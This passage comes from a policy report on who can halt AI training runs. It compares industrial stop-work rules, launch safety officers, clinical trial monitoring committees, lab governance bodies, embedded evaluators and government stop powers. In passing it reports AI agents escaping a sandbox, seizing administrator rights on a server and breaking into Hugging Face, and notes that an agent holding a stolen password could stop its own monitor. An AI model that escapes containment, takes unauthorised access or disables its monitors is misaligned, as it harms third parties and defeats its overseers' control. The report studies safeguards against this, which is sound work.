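The offshore rule is a better model for an AI laboratory than the Department of Energy's, because its definition of danger includes serious harm to the environment as well as to people. The Department of Energy's wording protects workers from hazards on the job, so it would not cover an agent that attacks another company but puts no researcher in physical danger. Following the offshore rule, a laboratory could let staff stop a run if they reasonably believe it is about to affect somebody else's systems. It would have to accept some mistaken stops, because a suspicious line in a log is harder to interpret than a gas leak.

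### The range safety officer

Rocket launches use a narrower form of authority. At the main US government launch ranges, an officer traditionally called the range safety officer can order a rocket destroyed in flight. This officer works for the range, not for the rocket's owner. Before launch, analysts mark limits on a map to protect populated areas. During flight, computers keep estimating where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If the estimated point crosses a limit, the officer sends the command to end the flight.

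Other people set the limits before the launch, so the officer does not have to weigh an expensive satellite against a town while the rocket is in the air. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for commercial launches, the operator must also abort if tracking data is invalid and further flight could cross a limit.

Onboard computers now make this decision for many rockets. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began flying with an autonomous system in 2017. Such systems react faster than people and do not depend on a radio link, but their orders still have to take effect. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system triggered the destruct charges, but the rocket took about forty seconds to break apart. OpenAI's September incident had a similar weak point. The monitor detected the escape, but the automatic shutdown failed.

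The comparison fits some AI stop conditions better than others. A connection from a sealed sandbox to the live internet is much like a rocket crossing a line on a map, so a laboratory can give a machine the authority to halt the run without debate. Nobody can draw such a line around every kind of deception or sabotage. A rocket's ascent also lasts minutes and follows well-understood physics, while a training run may last weeks and produce behaviour that its designers never considered. The broader authority of a stop-work rule is more useful for behaviour that nobody can define in advance.

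### Letting junior staff halt a training run

In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed letting either technical staff or leaders call an emergency pause in AI training. The proposal is for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Junior technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the pause would need senior approval.

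Her main reason is that the technical teams working directly with a model will be the first to know about a new danger. If they can only report it, the run continues while the message goes up the chain. As a precedent, she cites CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. Within a year, it had cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it on to its final recipients. A junior engineer with the power to pause a run could act without waiting for anyone to pass on a warning.

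She also wants less urgent ways to disagree. Staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel, and each concern would have to be resolved. A representative would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous. The thresholds for reporting a capability would be well below those for pausing, so leaders would normally hear about a problem before anyone had to stop the run.

One objection to letting any engineer halt a run is the risk of false alarms. If a hundred engineers could each halt a run, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless event for a dangerous one, the chance of a needless halt would be about 63 per cent. Philosophers call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most inclined to act, and that person may also be the most mistaken. Requiring two engineers to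 agree would reduce needless halts, but it would also delay necessary ones.

The need for senior approval also limits the damage, because the most worried engineer can decide what happens for the next few hours but not whether the project continues. Toyota's assembly lines have long used a similar compromise. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the leader cannot clear the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule works in much the same way, except that a monitor raises the alarm instead of a worker.

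Letting staff halt a run need not waste much time, provided that somebody senior reviews each pause quickly. Suppose staff mistakenly halted a laboratory's main run 25 times in a year, and each pause lasted four hours. The run would lose 100 hours, slightly more than 1 per cent of the year. By comparison, OpenAI's single two-week pause in the summer of 2026 lasted 336 hours. The 100-hour estimate leaves out restart time and work lost since the last checkpoint, which could be substantial if pauses were frequent.

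Misuse is harder to rule out. A researcher might halt another team's run to free its chips, or an outsider might steal an employee's password and stop all of the laboratory's work. An agent with that password could stop the program monitoring it. A laboratory can limit these abuses by recording who orders each halt and requiring a new reason before the same person can stop the same run again. It should also separate the power to stop research jobs from the power to restart them or switch off the monitors, so that someone who misuses the stop can delay an experiment but cannot let a dangerous one run.

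The senior person who approves a restart may be the executive whose deadline is at risk. If that executive can end the pause without giving a reason, the junior engineer can only delay the work by a few hours. Requiring a written explanation, as the offshore rule does for a restart, would at least leave a record of whether anyone had addressed the engineer's concern.

### Why people do not use the power they have

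These arrangements all assume that people will use their authority, but often they do not. Every rider who passed the man trapped on the Somerville escalator had the right to stop it. Perez recounts that two of them briefly tried to free him by hand, but it was a transit employee who eventually stopped the escalator.

Indifference is not a full explanation. Perez cites a study of video footage that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Some riders in Somerville tried to help. Perhaps they did not think of the button, or did not feel entitled to press it.

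Perez also looked at how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, harms from false or misleading information mostly continued because nobody had the legal authority to intervene, while harms from agents more often continued because nobody had the technical means. These figures probably understate how often stops succeed, since an early stop may prevent an incident from being reported. But they suggest that better training alone would not have helped in many of the agent cases.

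Research on industrial workers suggests that social pressure discourages them from intervening when they see unsafe work. The RAD Group, a consultancy, surveyed several thousand employees in 2010 and found that they intervened in only about two in five of the unsafe situations they noticed. Many expected the other person to become angry or defensive. The consultancy sells training in speaking up, so it had an interest in finding a problem. The title of a 2018 study in the journal *Safety Science* describes another obstacle: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done".

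The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how fear and misjudgement can combine to keep people from using stop-work authority, which everyone on the oil rig had. On April 20, 2010, the crew got an abnormal result from a well pressure test, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on. The well blew out that evening and eleven people died. In a survey shortly before the accident, only about half of the workers interviewed said they could report risky situations without reprisal. But fear may not have been the deciding factor that night, because people who believe a reassuring explanation see no reason to stop. OpenAI's staff may have been in a similar position on June 27, when they traced an alert to an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking.

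The thirty-minute rule can help with misjudgement by requiring a pause by default when the explanation is uncertain. Drills can help too. A laboratory could plant realistic alerts without warning the people on call and measure how long they take to halt a run. This would also show whether staff know which command to use and whether it works.

Fear of retaliation needs a different remedy. In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms, but staff at any laboratory had reason to wonder whether they might be punished for speaking up.

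California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further in her government project and protect people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

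But these protections cover disclosing information, not halting a run. An engineer who stops an expensive run on a reasonable suspicion that turns out to be wrong may have disclosed nothing that the law covers. The Department of Energy's rule does protect the act of stopping. In its August rule, OpenAI states when it expects staff to pause a run, but does not promise that a mistaken pause made in good faith will not count against them.

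## Stop authority for executives, boards and independent committees

The executive who reviews an engineer's halt is usually also responsible for the schedule and the budget. Clinical research has a similar conflict of interest, because the company that pays for a trial also hopes to sell the drug. The usual remedy is a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and advises whether it should continue. The monitoring board in the hormone trial was such a committee.

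### How a data monitoring committee works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its guidance on these committees in 2006 and published a draft revision in February 2024. The guidance is not legally binding. US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but the FDA recommends one for most trials that compare rates of death or serious illness.

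The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, usually chooses and pays the committee's members. Even a small committee has about three members, including doctors who know the disease and a statistician who knows how to interpret interim results. Some committees add an ethicist or a patient. People should not serve if they are treating patients in the trial or have a financial interest that the result could substantially affect. The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, since they may not judge the evidence fairly.

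The committee agrees on a charter with the sponsor before it sees any results. The charter covers when the committee will meet, what data it will receive, who may attend, how members declare conflicts of interest, and which statistical boundaries will guide it.

Committee meetings normally have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's leaders can discuss recruitment, missing data and other practical matters. They leave before the closed session, where the committee looks at unblinded results, which show how patients on each treatment are doing. A statistician, preferably one with no other role in the trial, prepares these results. If the doctors running the trial learned that the drug was doing well, they might change which patients they enrolled, and the sponsor might adjust the analysis to suit the trend. The minutes of the closed session therefore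 stay confidential until the trial ends.

The committee then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. When it recommends continuing, it normally gives no reasons, because they could reveal the results. The sponsor makes the decision. The sponsor of the oestrogen-only trial, for instance, stopped it after the board had failed to agree. But a sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop for safety would have to justify itself to the FDA and to ethics committees, whose own powers give the advice much of its force.

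### A dispute between a sponsor and its committee

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 per cent effective against symptomatic disease in a large, mostly American trial, based on data up to February 17. On the evening of the announcement, the trial's monitoring committee wrote to the company and to two US government agencies supporting the trial, objecting that AstraZeneca had used outdated and potentially misleading figures. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the committee's concern public shortly after midnight. On March 25 AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 per cent.

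The dispute was about publication, and the correction was small. But the committee got AstraZeneca to publish newer figures within three days, even though it could not give the company orders. It could do so because the institute received the letter too and was willing to publish the complaint. The institute had also convened the committee, which oversaw several government-backed vaccine trials. If AstraZeneca had chosen the members and been the only one to hear from them, the public might not have learned of the objection.

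### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own safety leaders, has no binding power. Under the Preparedness Framework, it recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand information, and the board can reverse them.

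The board committee's power is clearest for releases. According to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report, OpenAI made it an independent committee in September 2024, with the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. When Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year later, the terms also gave the committee oversight of model development and let it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model. It is less clear whether the committee could order a halt to training, since the strongest measure in the terms is halting a release.

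The committee's members now sit on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to present material changes in the framework to these members and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for the purposes of European law. OpenAI promises only to present the changes for oversight, which is a weaker commitment than asking for approval.

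OpenAI's safety reports on new models often include the advisory group's judgement of how dangerous a model's abilities are. But the company has not publicly credited the group or the board committee with any of its 2026 halts. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays to releases. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential.

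At least one committee member, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argued in lectures that AI developers should probably slow down now (Christiano and Wiblin). He was speaking only for himself. Outsiders cannot tell whether he has made the same case inside the committee, or whether the other members disagreed.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive jointly judged whether safeguards were adequate, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy may have removed some of these duties.

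In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He knows the models far better than an outsider could, but someone in his position would not be allowed on a clinical trial's monitoring committee.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to a trial committee in one respect, because its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust would gain the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. That power could matter a great deal over several years, but it would not stop a run this week. The trustees cannot order a halt and would have to work through the directors they had chosen.

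Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The framework names the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council as examples but does not specify which council must approve the plan. A plan can include security for the model's weights, so it may affect development as well as release, but the framework does not explicitly give the councils the power to stop a run.

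| Body | Advises or binds | Training or release | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Both | Ratings of models' abilities; no known halt |
| OpenAI: chief executive or delegate | Binds | Both | Several halts in 2026, with no decision-maker named |
| OpenAI: board and its Safety and Security Committee | Can bind | Oversight of both; explicit power over release | No known halt |
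| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Binds, with the chief executive | Both | No known refusal |
| Anthropic: chief executive | Binds | Both | Announced the November hold |
| Anthropic: board | Can bind | Both, through company policy | No known halt |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neither; elects directors | Neither directly | No known halt |
| Google DeepMind: councils | Approve response plans | Both, depending on the plan | No known refusal |

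### Embedded evaluators

Most of the people in the table work for the company or direct it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes and finished models. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

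The argument for giving external evaluators access during development is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo had a stake in the idea because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports its case.

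Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on October 15 that METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues.

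METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, does need permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and in October was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

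OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The terms vary a good deal:

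- METR is studying misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It chooses its own priorities within that run. A second study of OpenAI's monitoring was agreed only in outline.
- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are looking for attempts by models to subvert human control over themselves or their successors.
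- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

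Access to people is the most contentious issue. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

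Restrictions on evaluators' conversations with staff matter especially when the evaluators are reviewing decisions about stopping. A log may show that an alert arrived at two in the morning, but an evaluator may need to ask the engineer why nobody acted on it. The evaluator may not know which engineer to ask for, and an engineer whose concern led to no action might be reluctant to talk if company representatives have to join the conversation.

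Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

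As of December 2026, no published terms let an embedded evaluator at either company halt or hold a run. Amodei wrote in September that pacing AI development should leave time for companies to make their models safe and for "third party evaluators to confirm this". That sounds like a condition for going ahead, but he did not describe how an evaluator could withhold confirmation. In his November essay, he proposed putting embedded evaluators into law.

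For now, evaluators put pressure on companies mainly by publishing, which can be slow. Apollo's work will take four months, and OpenAI's terms include disclosure periods, which usually give a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders read about it. The Hugging Face break-in came 15 days after agents seized administrator rights on an OpenAI server. An evaluator who noticed the seizure on the first day could have warned the company, but a published report would probably have come too late.

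### What the White House Accord adds

On September 29, 2026, between Amodei's first essay and the first appointments, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is one page long and voluntary. Each company agreed to put controls on its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator would then assess them as well.

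According to the accord text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company must designate an independent committee of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

That last duty could be demanding. Directors who must make sure a problem is fixed need some way to act if executives refuse, and stopping the run would be an obvious one, but the Accord does not mention halting. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and a narrow test.

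The Accord improves on the September promises in one way, by extending outside assessment to four companies beyond the two that Amodei and Altman spoke for. But its standard is lower, because an auditor can assess controls without anything like an employee's access. OpenAI linked its November programme to the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### What an AI committee could borrow from clinical trials

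A trial committee works from a protocol, the written plan for the trial. An AI committee could use the stop sheet for the invented run in the same way, provided that it received the sheet before launch and nobody could loosen it without telling the committee. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it already documents the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A similar list would be useful for a training run.

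A defined population is harder to reproduce. The women in the hormone trial had agreed to take part, and the possible benefits and harms both fell on them, so their monitoring board could weigh extra strokes against fewer hip fractures. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in ExploitGym and had nothing to gain from it. A committee can define a population of trajectories for statistical purposes, but it can't use that definition to decide how much risk to outsiders is acceptable. A simpler rule would be that no benefit to the company can justify harm to outsiders.

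AI companies could also find members with no financial stake in the result. Anthropic's trustees already have none, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets similar criteria for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an embedded evaluator still depends on the company for access, and it might lose the next assessment after a damning report, at least while the arrangement is voluntary.

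Intellectual independence would be harder to achieve. A trial sponsor would hesitate to appoint somebody who had publicly argued that the drug was dangerous. Applied strictly to AI, that standard could exclude Christiano, who has said that building AI as fast as possible would bring roughly even odds of an AI takeover. It would also exclude anyone who had publicly dismissed the danger. Nearly everyone who understands these systems well has an opinion about them, so a committee would do better to include people who disagree with each other and to publish its members' interests.

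Trial committees and embedded AI evaluators also differ in their access to information, which choosing different members can't fix. A trial committee sees results that the sponsor does not, whereas an embedded evaluator sees only part of what the company sees. The company's control over information is a better objection to embedded evaluators than its role in choosing them. The organisation being watched usually chooses both kinds of group, so critics who object only to that are holding AI evaluators to a higher standard than trial committees.

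A laboratory could narrow the gap by sending its monitoring alerts to its staff and the committee's own analyst at the same time. The analyst would do the job of the independent statistician in a trial. Somebody would also have to pay for enough analysts. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

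Trial committees are also slow. The hormone board recommended stopping three months after the date of the data that first crossed its limit, while the invented AI run lasts only 20 days. A committee would be little use during a break-in, but it could be very useful at the planned stops, where there is time to read the evidence, and in deciding whether to extend an emergency pause.

### Binding power or advice

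The best argument for binding power is that companies currently interpret their own thresholds, as OpenAI did in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex in February and its Critical level in July. An adviser can object to such an interpretation, but an executive can continue anyway.

Advice is enough in clinical trials because a regulator backs it. The same is true in the banking precedent that Amodei mentions, where a supervisor who works among a bank's staff usually cannot cancel a loan, but the agency that employs the supervisor can order the bank to change its conduct. No such agency backs METR. An AI company that copies only the advisory part of these arrangements gets a weaker check than a drug company or a bank has.

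But binding power has drawbacks even if its holders are competent. An evaluator who can stop a run becomes partly responsible for every run that continues, and may be slow to admit having missed something. Halting also takes operational knowledge that outsiders may lack, such as which jobs depend on a server or what an abrupt stop would leave running. And companies would probably grant less access to people who could stop their work. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even before anyone offered evaluators the power to halt.

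A formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it or when others ignore it. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's deployment of models above a certain capability but did not cover decisions to train them. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

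OpenAI's directors had full legal authority when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had not been trying to halt a run, so the comparison is loose. Still, a committee that ordered an expensive halt might face the same pressure from staff and investors, especially if it could not point to a rule they had accepted beforehand.

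These objections are weaker if the outside committee's power is narrow. A company could write the stop conditions, give the committee binding authority to decide whether a run has met one, and let its own engineers decide how to carry out the halt. In the July dispute, the committee would have ruled on whether "many" systems meant three or thirty, but it could not have added a new reason to stop.

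The committee or an embedded evaluator could have the power to order a short pause for dangers that no stop condition covers. Suppose an evaluator could pause a run for up to 72 hours, at most four times a year. If every pause were needless and stopped all the company's work, the company would lose 12 days, or about 3 per cent of the year. After 72 hours, the evaluator's view would become advice again, and executives who rejected it would have to give the board committee their reasons in writing. The evaluator should be free to publish the fact that executives rejected the advice.

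## Stop orders by governments and research regulators

A clinical trial's monitoring committee can only recommend stopping the trial, but the FDA can order it to stop. Governments have similar powers over several other kinds of hazardous research. Their powers over AI are newer, and nearly all concern products that people already use.

### Clinical holds

The FDA's stop order, called a clinical hold, can keep a trial from starting or halt one in progress. For the first trials of a drug in people, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and a misleading or incomplete investigators' briefing document. The FDA can also issue a hold if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, so it doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. It can also put a later trial on hold if the design clearly cannot meet the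 trial's aims.

The sponsor of a drug trial must wait 30 days after the FDA receives its application, then may begin if the FDA has not objected. Once a trial is running, the FDA can order a hold at any time, even by telephone. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain why, and the director of the responsible FDA division must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. During a full hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and patients already taking it must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

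In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. In January 2000, after an inspection found breaches of the trial's rules, the FDA halted all human trials run by the institute that ran the trial. The order protected patients in trials where nobody had yet been hurt.

The FDA can order a hold over missing information because American law forbids shipping an unapproved drug for use in people without a research exemption. Nobody needs an exemption to start an AI training run. A law that let an AI regulator order holds would therefore also have to specify what a laboratory must file before a run, or the regulator might not know there was a run to stop.

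### Ethics boards

Most federally funded research on people in the United States, and most drug trials, need approval from an ethics board, formally called an institutional review board. A board has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if a study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. It must give its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution and the responsible federal agency.

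The institution's officials can refuse to run a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one the board has rejected. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only advise.

A federal office can also stop research across a whole institution. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. In July the Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, except where stopping would harm the participants. The office let the research resume within days, under conditions.

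All this authority is limited to research with human participants, which the rules define as living people about whom a researcher obtains information. A university study of whether a chatbot can change voters' minds would normally go to an ethics board. ExploitGym probably would not, even at a university, because its subjects were AI agents. The rules were not written for bystanders such as the people at Hugging Face.

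### The gain-of-function pauses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. On October 17, 2014, after a series of safety lapses in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Tests on naturally occurring strains could continue unless researchers expected them to have that effect.

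The government asked researchers who already had public or private funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted. Either the original definition covered much work that was safe enough to continue, or the NIH granted exemptions too easily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

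The second pause covered more kinds of research than the first. In an executive order of May 5, 2025, President Trump told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new oversight policy was ready. The definition covered work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and involved any of seven kinds of result, including resistance to treatment and the ability to infect new hosts. The order also ended funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

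A government can pause funding quickly because it needs no new law to withhold its own money. But a pause cannot stop work that others fund, and the 2025 order left privately funded research to a later strategy. The leading AI laboratories fund their training with money from investors and customers, so such a pause would hardly affect them. It could still stop AI research at universities that depend on federal grants.

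### Forty instruments for governing AI

Perez looked for stopping powers in forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He counted a provision as binding if it let an authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the ability to halt as part of the system. He left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and does not claim that the list is complete. Seven of the forty had a binding provision:

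| Law | What triggers a stop | Who can or must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk to health, safety or rights; breach of the rules | Users suspend a system; authorities take it off the market |
| California AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | The provider revokes the licence within 96 hours |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal content; refusal to correct it | The provider stops the content; regulators suspend the service |
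| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach | The provider limits or stops the service; regulators can order a stop |
| Korea, informatisation act | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown |
| Korea, AI act (2026) | Breach of safety duties | The science minister orders the firm to end the violation |
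| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | A serious incident | The developer suspends or recalls the system; agencies can require it |

Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others block a service or a particular use, and the system may keep running elsewhere.

None of the seven instruments settles how to coordinate a stop. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different firms may control them, but no instrument provides for action at several of them at once. None requires anyone to preserve the full evidence of what happened. China's 2026 measures come closest, by requiring a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. None of the seven sets out complete conditions for resuming.

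Under most of these laws, as under the company frameworks, the firm decides whether a trigger has been met, or at least supplies the evidence. Perez counts only two risk-based triggers as independent of the firm: the Korean test of imminent harm, and a temporary power in Vietnam to stop existing systems that the authorities consider likely to cause serious harm.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

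Perez's finding that about 80 per cent of incidents had no stop comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version, used 80 to develop his questions, and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classify the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. The models first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents. For the 1,213 left, they judged what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible.

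In 972 incidents nothing stopped the system. The 241 stops divide as follows:

- Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases.
- Government agencies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems.
- An automatic or built-in cutoff worked in 32 cases.

Public authorities stopped the system in 99 incidents, or about 8 per cent of the total. In one case that was close to an experiment, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. The department could do so because the company needed a permit to run the tests.

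The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, and about feasibility in only 60 per cent. Because "no stop" was so common, they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46 for the first question, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 per cent agreement. It was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set, though after seeing a preview of 200 incidents. He also checked 24 of the harder or more serious cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. That sample is too small and selective to give an error rate, but it shows that the models could agree and still be wrong.

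The main result is fairly robust to these problems, because resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86 per cent. The finding that most of the missing stops were due to a lack of legal authority rather than technology is less robust, because Perez classified deepfakes and similar material as legal gaps by rule, even though reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either.

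A larger difficulty in applying the study to experiments is that its database covers deployed systems. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles or robots. The study is good evidence that public authorities seldom interrupt reported AI harms, but it doesn't measure how often laboratories halt dangerous runs.

### What the EU AI Act reaches

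The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build this in, and the organisation using it must assign people who can operate it. That organisation must also suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

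National authorities can require a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but no public authority may press a system's stop button itself.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce orders requiring a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require safeguards after an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

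Almost none of this applies to a run inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, though not tests in real-world conditions. Heavy internal use is less clearly exempt, because using a system for one's own purposes within the EU can count as putting it into service. If the Hugging Face breach had happened a month later, the Commission might have been able to order GPT-5.6 Sol off the European market, but it would have had no obvious power over the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage.

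The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it promise to proceed with developing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This could require a company to halt training, but the company makes the determination itself.

### California, New York and Illinois

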